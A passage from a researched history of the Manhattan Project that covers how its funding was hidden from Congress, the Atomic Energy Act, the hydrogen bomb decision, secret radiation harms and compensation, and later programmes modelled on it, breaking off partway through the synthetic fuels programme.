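| K-25 gaseous diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | $512 million | 27% |
| Y-12 electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge | $478 million | 25% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | $199 million | 11% |
| Hanford plutonium works | $390 million | 21% |
| Uranium, graphite and other special materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
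| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% |

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that nearly three-quarters of the money went on plant and the rest on operations, which he takes as a sign that the government was building a weapons industry rather than just three bombs. Factory towns were much harder to hide than a laboratory, but the scale of other war spending made the project easier to conceal. Brookings estimates that the United States spent more than three times as much on tanks.

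The Army paid for the bomb out of appropriations that Congress had voted, or thought it had voted, for other purposes. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson told Stimson that the funds had come from the Corps of Engineers' appropriation and from one called "Expediting Production", which Patterson supervised himself. The Nuclear Museum says that the project's leaders made up the second title as a disguise, but Patterson's memorandum suggests that it was simply a general War Department fund with a name vague enough to cover almost anything. Nichols recalled in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview* that the department's budget officer, General George Richards, knew which sums were for the bomb.

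### Who in Congress knew

Harry Truman came close to finding out about the project in 1943. As a senator from Missouri, he chaired a committee that investigated waste in war production, and in June it began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, the site of the future Hanford plant. Groves had Stimson ask him to drop the matter. According to OSTI's *Harry Truman*, a short history from the Energy Department's information office, Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. Late in 1943, however, a Washington Post columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington state, and the Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn. Patterson recalled that the committee had once decided to visit Pasco and that the War Department had refused to allow it.

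By early 1944 the project expected to need at least $600 million for the next financial year, too much to hide without help from inside Congress. Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and General Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties. On 18 February they met House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin in Rayburn's office. Stimson described the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the bomb's likely power, and Marshall explained how the bomb fit into the plans for winning the war. The three leaders promised to support the project and to get the money through committee without revealing what it was for.

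In June, Stimson, Bush and General Richards gave the same briefing to Senate Majority Leader Alben Barkley, Minority Leader Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior members of the subcommittee that handled military appropriations. The four senators also promised silence. Truman was not in the group, even though his committee had asked the most persistent questions.

That made seven of the 531 members of Congress. A reporter who reconstructed the story, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, puts the number at seven or eight and says they helped to pass $800 million in funding. In one anecdote from the interview, Rayburn saw one of the seven talking to a journalist and looking guilty, so he took the journalist aside and told him a good American would not write the story.

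Other members were told only part of the story. Patterson and Marshall had told a House appropriations subcommittee, in secret and off the record, that some of the large sums they wanted were for a special project. In February 1945 Patterson and Richards told another subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and was most important to winning the war. They declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object. By then the Army had spent nearly two-thirds of what the project would cost through the end of 1945.

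One member, Albert Engel, objected. A Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, he had heard rumours of waste and had already tried to visit Oak Ridge. On 24 February 1945 Patterson, Groves and a colleague met him in the office of John Taber, another committee member, with a third congressman, Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them that this was the department's most secret and most important project, and that he did not know its nature himself. He rebuked Engel for having dictated a letter about it to a stenographer. Engel answered that he had a duty to ask what the department was spending public money on, and threatened to demand an investigation.

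The next day Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of the project's spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Stimson and Taber then talked Engel out of raising the matter on the House floor by promising him a visit to some of the outlying installations.

In May 1945, less than three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, Groves got Truman's approval to take five members of the House Appropriations Committee on a two-day tour of Oak Ridge. The members were chairman Clarence Cannon, George Mahon, Buell Snyder, Taber and Engel. They left convinced that the Army had spent the money well. No comparable group of senators saw any of the plants until after Japan surrendered.

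The seven leaders could have refused the money, and their agreement gave the project some democratic approval. But they had no staff or independent experts, and they had promised not to discuss the project with anyone who could have advised them. When Engel asked what the money was for, Patterson offered him the price of the roads, which shows how officials can answer questions about a secret project without revealing much.

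### From the May-Johnson bill to the McMahon bill

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the bomb's existence, and Congress then had to decide who would run the plants. The War Department already had a draft bill. Two of its lawyers, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had written it for Stimson's Interim Committee, building on earlier work by Bush and Conant. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945.

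The May-Johnson bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission with a powerful full-time administrator, and serving officers could have held the top posts. Groves supported a commission independent of every existing agency. In testimony reproduced by the National Security Archive, he told Congress that the commission should have "complete authority over all activities in the field". Scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge campaigned against the bill, objecting to the military's role and the severity of the security rules. The bill never passed.

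Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill on 20 December. It proposed full-time civilian commissioners and tried to separate basic scientific information, which anyone could publish, from related technical information, which the commission would control. McMahon's side largely won on civilian control, but legislators found it hard to draw the line between the two kinds of information. In early 1946 news broke of Soviet atomic espionage in Canada and the United States, and many members concluded that the existing espionage law was too weak. They dropped the distinction and put nearly all the information under control. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in June, the House passed it by 265 votes to 79 in July, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

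### What the Atomic Energy Act changed

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the plants, the laboratories and the bombs from the Army to a new Atomic Energy Commission, which took over on 1 January 1947. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Act also made the commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the facilities for making it. Private companies could still run the plants under contract, as DuPont and Union Carbide had done, but they had to accept frequent inspections.

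Two committees advised the commission. The General Advisory Committee, nine civilians appointed by the president, dealt with scientific and technical questions. The Military Liaison Committee represented the War and Navy Departments, and the commission had to consult it on anything to do with weapons. If the officers objected to a decision, they could take it to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could take it to the president for a final ruling.

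The Act gave the president more explicit control over weapons than Truman had exercised in 1945. The commission could make bombs only with his express consent, which lapsed unless he renewed it at least once a year. The strike order of July 1945, by contrast, had stayed in force until someone intervened. The president also decided every year how much fissionable material to produce, and the armed forces could have bombs only if he directed the commission to deliver them. In July 1948 the military asked for custody of the stockpile and Truman refused.

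Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, to oversee the commission. The commission had to keep the committee fully and currently informed, and every bill on atomic energy went through the committee, which had its own staff and the power to write laws. This was a large change from 1944, when seven leaders had heard one briefing each. But the committee kept most of what it learned to itself, so other members of Congress still had to trust what it told them.

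The Act protected what it called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Ordinarily a document becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was secret from the start, until the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Nobody could see it without an FBI investigation and the commission's approval. The maximum penalty for passing it on was death, if a jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the United States.

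It remains unclear how far the law applies to what private citizens work out for themselves. The main test came in 1979, when the Energy Department obtained a temporary court order stopping the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had compiled the article from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the question.

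The Act also banned any exchange with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were working. In practice, this ended most of the cooperation that Roosevelt had promised Churchill. McMahon had not known about the Quebec Agreement when he wrote his bill, and later told Churchill that he would have acted differently if he had. One result of keeping Congress ignorant was that it legislated on atomic energy without having seen the most important treaty-like commitment on the subject.

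### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

The hardest case for the new arrangements came after the Soviet test of August 1949. Some scientists and officials, including the physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful.

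The commission asked the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of its nine members met at the end of October 1949, and all eight opposed the all-out effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought the United States should never make such a weapon, because its power had no limit and it could become an instrument of genocide. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi also condemned it on moral grounds, but proposed that the president invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. Three of the five commissioners, including chairman David Lilienthal, then advised Truman against going ahead. Strauss and Gordon Dean disagreed.

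The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the work to proceed. So did McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee and wrote to Truman urging him to build the bomb. Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended that he continue, though Lilienthal said he still had serious doubts. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. The meeting lasted about seven minutes, and he announced the same day that the work would continue.

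The objectors fared much better than Szilard had in 1945. The Act gave them a formal advisory role but no veto. Their advice reached the president months before he decided, but Truman overruled both the scientific committee and the majority of the commission that Congress had set up to run atomic energy. The Joint Committee, Congress's own watchdog, had pushed against the objectors' advice. It did not restrain the weapons programme, but its job was to see that elected people knew what was going on, and in this case they did.

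The public knew much less, and learned of the argument partly by accident. On 1 November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, co-sponsor of the May-Johnson bill, let slip on television that scientists were working on a far more powerful bomb. The Washington Post picked up the remark later that month. Truman announced in a few sentences that he had directed the commission to continue its work on the weapon. The advisers' report stayed secret until the 1970s.

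The same law restricted scientists who tried to explain the weapon afterwards. In the spring of 1950 the physicist Hans Bethe wrote an article about the hydrogen bomb for Scientific American. He said its technical content was already public, but the commission made the magazine cut several passages and burn 3,000 printed copies.

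## Harms that nuclear secrecy hid for decades

The secrecy rules that led the Atomic Energy Commission to burn copies of Scientific American also kept people from learning that the bomb programme had put them at risk. Hospital patients, ranchers in New Mexico and farming families around Hanford learned this decades later, usually because reporters or campaigners had pressed for the records. The Soviet government also hid a 1957 explosion at a plutonium plant for decades.

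### The plutonium injections

In August 1944 a vial burst in the face of Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist at Los Alamos, and some plutonium went into his mouth. Louis Hempelmann, the health director, pumped Mastick's stomach but could not tell how much plutonium was left in his body. Hundreds of workers would soon be handling the metal. Doctors already knew that workers who licked their brushes while painting watch dials with radium had developed bone disease and cancer.

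To estimate a worker's exposure from urine samples, the doctors needed to know how much of a dose the body excretes, and they decided to find out by injecting people. Oppenheimer authorised the research that month but wanted any work on human subjects done elsewhere. In March 1945 he gave his "personal endorsement" to a plan to inject a hospital patient. Most of the public record of what followed comes from the *ACHRE Report*, which the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a panel appointed by President Clinton, published in 1995.

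Between April 1945 and July 1947 doctors injected eighteen patients with plutonium: eleven in Rochester, New York, three in Chicago, three in California and one at Oak Ridge. They also gave uranium to six people and polonium to five. They did not expect any of these patients to benefit. The first plutonium patient was Ebb Cade, an Oak Ridge construction worker who was in hospital after a car accident but otherwise apparently healthy. For the rest, the doctors mostly chose people who seemed unlikely to live another ten years, because a cancer caused by plutonium would take about that long to appear. Some of the diagnoses were wrong. Albert Stevens, a house painter in California, had been diagnosed with stomach cancer but did not have it, and he lived another twenty years.

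In 1974 Atomic Energy Commission investigators examined sixteen of the patients' charts and found evidence of consent in only one. A Chicago researcher recalled telling patients that the injection might help other people. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded that, apart from the polonium patients, who may have volunteered, the subjects probably did not know that the injections were not part of their treatment.

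The commission learned of the experiments when it took over from the Army in January 1947, and its officials soon decided to hide them. Hymer Friedell, a doctor and the project's former deputy medical director, had recommended releasing a report on two Chicago patients because it revealed nothing that the rules protected. A declassification officer refused, warning of a "devastating lawsuit". On 17 April a memorandum by Colonel O. G. Haywood made such refusals general policy. The Deseret News' *fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quoted his instruction to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Notes in the Department of Energy's *DOE Openness* show that the declassification staff at first applied the rule even to routine checks on plant workers.

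That same month the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, ruled that doctors could experiment on patients only if there was some prospect of benefit and two doctors certified in writing that the patient had agreed. The commission then used these conditions to decide which older experiments it could reveal. None of the seventeen plutonium injections made by then met them, so the injections stayed secret, which helped keep the patients from finding out what doctors had done to them.

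The main scientific report on the injections became the basis for plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971. In 1973 researchers paid by the commission examined surviving patients without telling them the real reason, and told relatives of the dead that the study concerned past medical treatment. The commission began its own inquiry a year later. *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, a staff report of the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, described the experiments again in October 1986 but attracted little attention. The injections became national news only in late 1993, when Eileen Welsome of the Albuquerque Tribune identified several of the patients by name and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began opening the files.

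### Fallout from the Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the project tested its first bomb at the Trinity site in southern New Mexico. Nearly half a million people lived within 150 miles, some of them about a dozen miles away. Groves had soldiers ready to evacuate the nearest towns, but nobody warned the residents. The bomb exploded on a 100-foot tower, low enough to draw up a great deal of soil, and the cloud dropped radioactive dust as it drifted north-east.

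Army monitors followed the fallout cloud from the Trinity test by car. About twenty miles out they found high radiation readings in a canyon, and then a family they had not known was living nearby. They evacuated no one. The commander of the local air base told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded harmlessly. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, reported to Groves that the fallout had been potentially a very serious hazard over a strip about 90 miles long and 30 miles wide. He advised holding any later test at a site with no one living within 150 miles.

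When the government announced the bomb in August, people in the area learned what the flash had been. But they went on drinking rainwater from their roofs and milk from local cows, and nobody measured how much radioactive material they had taken in. In 2020, researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid. The figure is very uncertain because they had to reconstruct people's diets from the memories of elderly residents.

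Records of the Trinity fallout came out piecemeal, and local people connected them with the illnesses in their families. Tina Cordova founded the Tularosa Basin Downwinders Consortium, which has campaigned for about two decades for compensation, according to KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026). Downwinders are people who lived where the wind carried fallout.

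### Hanford and the Green Run

The Hanford plants dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract plutonium, which released radioactive iodine through the stacks. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so operators could reduce the release by letting the fuel cool longer before dissolving it. In the rush to make bombs, they often did not wait, and the early plants had no filters. Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947, compared with 15 to 24 curies from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station.

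Radioactive iodine settled on pasture and got into cows' milk, and from there into children's thyroid glands. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Destructive Legacy of Plutonium Reprocessing*, a government study later found that as many as two million people had received potentially harmful amounts of radiation.

Hanford's managers knew that radioactive iodine was escaping and did not tell the people living nearby. During the war DuPont proposed a practice evacuation, but Groves refused, saying it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project". In 1946 a Hanford biologist, Karl Herde, toured local farms posing as "Dr. George Herd" of the Department of Agriculture. Two security agents kept the farmers talking while he held an instrument to the animals' throats to measure the radioactive iodine in their thyroids.

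Sources disagree about whether the managers understood the danger from milk. James Thomas, a former activist and paralegal who wrote the Arms Control Association's account, says they knew that milk was contaminated in the first year. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which worked from a larger set of records, found that scientists had not recognised milk as the main route of exposure by 1949. But Herde's visits show that officials suspected a problem with livestock by 1946 and chose to investigate it without telling the farmers.

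The Air Force caused the best-known release on purpose. After the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949, it wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants by detecting the gases they gave off. Hanford's emissions were by then so clean that aircraft could follow them for less than two miles. On 25 October, representatives of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which had taken over the site from DuPont, agreed to a dirty run. Operators dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of 90 or more, and left the gas scrubbers switched off.

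The Green Run released about 7,800 curies of iodine on the night of 2 December 1949, roughly twice the forecast, according to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The weather was unfavorable, and the plume hung over the area for several days. Monitors found contamination up to 400 times the permitted level on plants and up to 80 times the limit in animals' thyroids. Officials later disagreed about who had let the test go ahead. Jack Healy of Hanford's safety division said that he had made the decision, while another official recalled that the Air Force had made it against the commission's wishes.

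Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to staff negligible but wrote that the safety division would resist a repeat. The advisory committee thought the run had quite limited effects on public health, since it added only about 1 per cent to the iodine released in the peak years. The intelligence benefit also seems to have been small, since the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work do not mention the Green Run.

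The Energy Department released 19,000 pages of Hanford records in February 1986, after pressure from local people. In *Karen Dorn Steele's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), the reporter who broke the story of the Green Run test describes finding it through freedom-of-information requests. The department released most of the report on the test in 1989, but the Air Force was still withholding several passages in 1993.

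In July 1990 Energy Secretary James Watkins made the first official admission that Hanford's iodine releases could have affected people's health (Los Angeles Times, 1990). A federally funded study of more than 3,000 people who had lived in the area as young children concluded in 2002 that the iodine had not raised their rate of thyroid cancer. Critics said the study had not allowed properly for uncertainty about the doses. Hanford had collected too few samples to settle the matter.

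### The explosion near Kyshtym

Mayak, in the southern Urals, was the Soviet counterpart of Hanford. On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste there exploded after its cooling system failed. The explosion released about 20 million curies. Most of this fell close by, but the wind carried about 2 million curies over an area with some 270,000 residents. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city beside the plant did not appear on maps. Mayak's figures are not directly comparable with Hanford's, because Mayak's waste contained strontium-90, which stays dangerous for decades, while the iodine-131 from Hanford was gone within a few months.

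Within about ten days the authorities moved around 1,000 people out of the worst-hit villages, and over the next two years they moved about 10,000 in all, without telling them why. A regional newspaper explained the glow in the sky as the northern lights.

The CIA had reports of an accident within a few years and also kept them secret. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the disaster in an article for New Scientist, assuming that Western experts already knew about it. The chairman of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA released some of its files in 1977 in response to a freedom-of-information request, and the Soviet government confirmed the accident in 1989, thirty-two years after it happened.

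The American government hid the Green Run for slightly longer than that. Democracy did not make disclosure faster in this case, but it gave American residents and reporters more ways to force it, such as demanding documents, suing and lobbying Congress. Soviet citizens had to wait until their government was ready to talk. Russia passed a compensation law for people affected by Mayak in 1993.

### Why the secrecy lasted

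Restricted Data stayed secret until someone acted to release it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials gave too little thought to when information would stop being sensitive, so it often stayed secret after the reason for secrecy had gone. Officials also withheld unclassified information. In the early 1950s, for instance, they told researchers that their results were not secret but should be kept from the press and public.

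The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both producing nuclear weapons and protecting people from the hazards of that work. It set the exposure limits, paid for the research on radiation and decided what to publish. In 1949 experts from the United States, Britain and Canada agreed that a worker's body should contain no more than 0.1 micrograms of plutonium. In January 1950 Wright Langham, a Los Alamos scientist who had worked on the plutonium injections, warned the commission that this limit could add millions of dollars to the laboratory's building costs. Four days later he and four others met in Washington without taking minutes, and the commission's head of medicine authorised a limit five times higher. The new limit may have been reasonable, and it was still in force in 1995, but outsiders could not check the reasoning behind it.

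The commission and the military did use expert panels, though not always independent ones. Between 1949 and 1952 the Army scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over a test site in Utah while trying to develop weapons that would contaminate land. Joseph Hamilton, who chaired the panel that reviewed the danger to civilians, strongly supported the weapons and had carried out plutonium injections in California. The advisory committee still judged that the panel had handled the risks responsibly. Hamilton proposed telling the public about the tests, partly because uranium prospectors with Geiger counters might discover them, but officials in Washington turned him down.

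People who suspected they had been harmed could not prove it without the records, and some records did not exist. Even the government had lost track of its deliberate releases of radiation. In 1993, GAO auditors documented thirteen, and the Defense and Energy Departments then found many more.

The committee accepted that the government had good reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run, since the Soviet Union could have disguised its plants if it had known what the Air Force was looking for. But the committee distinguished between hiding the purpose of an activity, hiding the technology and hiding the fact that people were at risk. The government kept bomb designs secret in many tests and still warned the public that a hazardous test was coming. The committee could not say whether a warning would have been possible at Hanford.

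### Wartime urgency and the medicine of the 1940s

Defenders of the people involved can point to the war, when the project urgently needed plutonium and had to protect the workers who made it. The injections led to a monitoring method that was still used, with small changes, in the 1990s. Doctors in the 1940s quite often experimented on patients without asking them, and a 1946 letter about the California injections described this as normal practice at the hospital.

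The committee agreed that concern for national security and worker safety had motivated the experiments, and it could not establish that the plutonium had physically harmed any particular patient. It still judged the injections unethical, with the possible exception of the polonium experiment. Even if the doctors had to keep the word "plutonium" secret, they did not have to give patients the false impression that they were being treated. The committee saw no reason the doctors could not have asked for volunteers, since people later wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission offering to take part in such research. All but one of its members agreed with its reading of the evidence.

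The timing also weakens the defence. Only three of the eighteen plutonium injections took place before Japan surrendered. The decision to hide them, the Green Run and the misleading examinations of 1973 all came after the war. Wartime urgency is a better explanation for Hanford's early releases. Advisers to the new commission decided that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate", and by 1949 daily iodine emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. But wartime urgency does not explain why people who had lived through those releases were not told about them until 1986.

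### Compensation

The committee recommended that the government pay people it had physically harmed and people whose part in an experiment it had hidden to avoid liability or embarrassment, according to the American Institute of Physics. President Clinton received the report on 3 October 1995 and apologised on the government's behalf. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for twelve people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium. Most of the money went to relatives, because nearly all the patients were dead.

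Congress had already passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which made one-off payments to people who developed certain illnesses after atmospheric bomb tests or uranium work, without requiring them to prove that radiation was the cause. Payments were originally $50,000 for people who had lived downwind of the tests, $75,000 for people who took part in them and $100,000 for uranium workers. By June 2022 the programme had paid more than $2.5 billion to over 39,000 claimants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2022). The programme covered people downwind of the Nevada test site but not those downwind of Trinity.

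The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act expired in 2024, and the Justice Department stopped taking new claims. Congress revived it in July 2025, eighty years after the Trinity test, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It raised the payment for downwinders to $100,000 and extended eligibility to downwinders in New Mexico, uranium workers employed up to 1990, and people who had lived, worked or gone to school in certain areas contaminated by Manhattan Project waste. Someone who spent a total of one year in New Mexico between 1944 and 1962 and later developed one of the listed cancers can now claim (New Mexico Political Report, *Downwinders have a new way to apply for compensation*, 2026).

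The table gives the claims made under the revived law, from the Justice Department's *Awards to Date 08/28/2026* (2026).

| Group | Claims filed | Approved | Amount awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | 26,531 | 3,992 | $399 million |
| People exposed to Manhattan Project waste | 23,444 | 5,365 | $243 million |
| Uranium workers | 1,530 | 323 | $32 million |
| Participants in tests | 204 | 70 | $7 million |
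| Total | 51,709 | 9,750 | $681 million |

The Justice Department (2026) announced on 17 November 2026 that awards had passed $1 billion. It had approved more than 14,000 of over 67,000 claims, so most applicants were still waiting. It had refused only 46 by the end of August, but it may have decided the simplest claims first.

A law passed in 2000 created a separate programme that pays weapons plant workers with radiation-linked illnesses $150,000 plus medical expenses. PSR Arizona's *Compensation Begins* (2024) describes the programme briefly. In the law, Congress acknowledged that the government had put workers at risk without their knowledge or consent, partly because it feared bad publicity, lawsuits and demands for hazard pay.

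From 1990 onwards, thousands of Hanford's downwinders had to sue the companies that had run the site. The companies argued that the federal government had been in charge of safety, and that nobody could link the iodine to particular cancers, according to Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997*. Six cases reached a jury in 2005, and the plaintiffs won two of them. The government had promised to cover the contractors' losses, much as Bush had proposed to Roosevelt in 1942, and within a few years it had spent more than $70 million on the litigation. The last cases were settled in 2015.

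The revived Act is due to expire again on 31 December 2027. Cordova says that it leaves out too many people, including two friends who campaigned with her and have prostate and bone cancer, which the Act does not cover. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) reports that James Moylan, Guam's delegate to Congress, introduced a bill on 17 August 2026 that would extend the deadline by fifteen years, add more illnesses, raise payments to $150,000 and cover people in Washington state exposed to Manhattan Project waste.

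## Earlier national goals that were promised a Manhattan Project

The illnesses and lawsuits that followed the Manhattan Project did little to harm its reputation for getting things done. President Nixon invoked it for cancer in 1971 and for energy in 1973, supporters of synthetic fuel cited it in 1979, and President Trump compared his vaccine programme to it in 2020. Politicians and campaigners have also called for Manhattan Projects on cybersecurity and Alzheimer's disease, but no such programme followed.

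### The cancer programme of 1971

In his State of the Union address on 22 January 1971, Nixon said it was time to turn the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" towards conquering cancer. He asked Congress for an extra $100 million, according to the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*. This brought his request for the next financial year to just over $332 million.

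The Nixon Library's *War on Cancer Subject Guide* (2023) recounts that the philanthropist Mary Lasker's foundation and other research groups had lobbied for such a programme. An advisory panel wanted a separate cancer agency. According to the Richard Nixon Foundation's *War On Cancer*, the panel's chairman, Benno Schmidt, argued that cancer could not be a national goal without one. Nixon kept the programme inside the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, so that cancer researchers could draw on other work there. But he proposed giving it a separate budget and a director who would answer directly to him.

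Nixon (1971), in *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, credited the atomic bomb and the moon landing to the country's "capacities for efficient management". He passed on his experts' warning that medical research was "a notoriously unpredictable enterprise", and he set no date for a cure. He signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971. Under the Act, the president appoints the director of the National Cancer Institute, who sends a budget request directly to the White House. The director mostly pays for research that scientists at universities and hospitals propose, which is very different from the way Groves ran his contractors.

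Cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States. The age-adjusted death rate rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. It is hard to say how much of the fall came from research the Act funded. The Cancer Letter's *The War on Cancer*, written 54 years after Nixon's speech, suggests the programme may be his greatest legacy. Nixon had not promised any result by a set date, so nobody had to explain why the cure did not arrive.

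### Project Independence, 1973

In the autumn of 1973, Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States during a war in the Middle East. On 7 November, Richard Nixon called for a national effort "in the spirit of Apollo, with the determination of the Manhattan Project" (Nixon, 1973). He said the country would be able to meet its energy needs from its own resources by 1980.

Nixon said he had ordered far more funding than the Manhattan Project had received. In June he had announced a five-year, $10 billion energy research programme, about five times the cost of the bomb before allowing for inflation. He also wanted "unified direction", but he had nobody in Groves's position and little legal authority. He complained that Congress had not passed a single major energy bill he had asked for. That evening he could limit fuel for aircraft and heating, tell federal offices to turn down the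 thermostat, and ask governors to lower speed limits.

Nixon also asked Congress for an energy research agency. In 1974 Congress created the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Project Independence therefore inherited part of the Manhattan Project's organisation. But a laboratory could not deliver energy independence, which depended on how much Americans drove, how much oil companies drilled and what fuel cost. *In the Spirit of Apollo, with the Determination of the Manhattan Project*, an essay on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, argues that the government's price controls and import allocation system turned a rise in the world oil price into an American energy crisis.

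In June 1979, six months before the 1980 deadline year, witnesses told senators that the country imported about half its petroleum. The share had been about a third in 1973. Nixon had resigned over Watergate in 1974 and never had to answer for the missed target.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, 1980 to 1986

Those witnesses wanted the government to build an industry that made oil and gas from coal, shale and tar sands. Their leaders were the lawyers Lloyd Cutler and Eugene Zuckert and the airline lobbyist Paul Ignatius. According to *Synfuel bandwagon*, they had sent the White House and Congress a plan for a $200 billion crash programme in April 1979, after the revolution in Iran disrupted oil supplies again.

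In the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs hearing *Synthetic Fuel Production* (1979), Senator William Proxmire said that supporters of synthetic fuel cited the Manhattan Project and the wartime synthetic rubber programme as proof that the government could develop technology quickly on a huge scale. "The wartime analogy does not fit," he said. The country had no alternative to synthetic rubber in 1942, but in 1979 it had many alternatives to synthetic oil, including conservation.

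The three sponsors themselves relied mainly on the rubber programme as their precedent. By 1945, 87 per cent of the rubber that Americans used was synthetic, nearly all of it from plants the government owned and private firms ran. The sponsors said that synthetic oil was a proven technology too, because Germany had fought the war on fuel made from coal. They wanted a capacity of 5 million barrels a day within five to ten years.

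*Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz, 2013), a doctoral thesis based on archives and about 90 interviews, describes how proposed energy plans grew in 1979. Early that year the House banking committee introduced a $2 billion plan, the full House passed one worth $3 billion, and a Senate committee began to consider $5 billion. President Carter then proposed $88 billion in July. Breetz finds that no major interest group had asked for anything so large. The oil industry and environmental groups opposed Carter's plan, and the coal industry supported it only reluctantly. She attributes its size to the president and Congress competing to look decisive in a crisis. The White House staff who drafted such plans were often new to energy and tended to set targets that engineers could not meet.

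Carter signed the Energy Security Act on 30 June 1980. It created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, an independent federal body, and set a production target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Carter (1980), in *Remarks Announcing the Nomination of John C. Sawhill To Be Chairman*, said the project would cost more than the interstate highways, the Marshall Plan and the space programme combined. The president appointed, and the Senate confirmed, seven directors who chose which projects to support. Reagan replaced Carter's choice of chairman with Edward Noble, and the board did not have all seven members until August 1982.

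Congress allowed for up to $88 billion but made much less available. By mid-1982 the Synthetic Fuels Corporation had about $14.9 billion, according to *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy*, a briefing for Congress (Rothberg, 1983). It used this money more like a bank than like the Army in the Manhattan Project. Private firms proposed, built and owned the plants, and sold the fuel on the open market. The corporation could guarantee their loans or promise to make up the difference if prices fell below an agreed level. More than 90 groups applied, and it rejected most of them as too weak or too early.

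Oil prices began to soften in mid-1982, and companies withdrew. In February 1983 Rothberg wrote that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement. The next year *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*, a GAO audit, found that the corporation had contracts for two projects with a combined planned output of 9,500 barrels a day, less than 2 per cent of the target. One was Cool Water in California, which turned coal into gas to generate electricity and worked well. The other, a Dow plant in Louisiana, was still under construction when Congress voted to close the corporation.

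Two larger plants had begun with aid from the Energy Department. Union Oil's shale plant in Colorado received $400 million in price guarantees in 1981, but technical faults kept it from working properly. In October 1985 the Synthetic Fuels Corporation awarded another $500 million to modify it, according to GAO. The Great Plains plant in North Dakota made gas from coal, but its sponsors abandoned it as unprofitable and defaulted on a federal loan of $1.54 billion (GAO, *Synthetic Fuels*, 1987). The department took over the plant and looked for a buyer.

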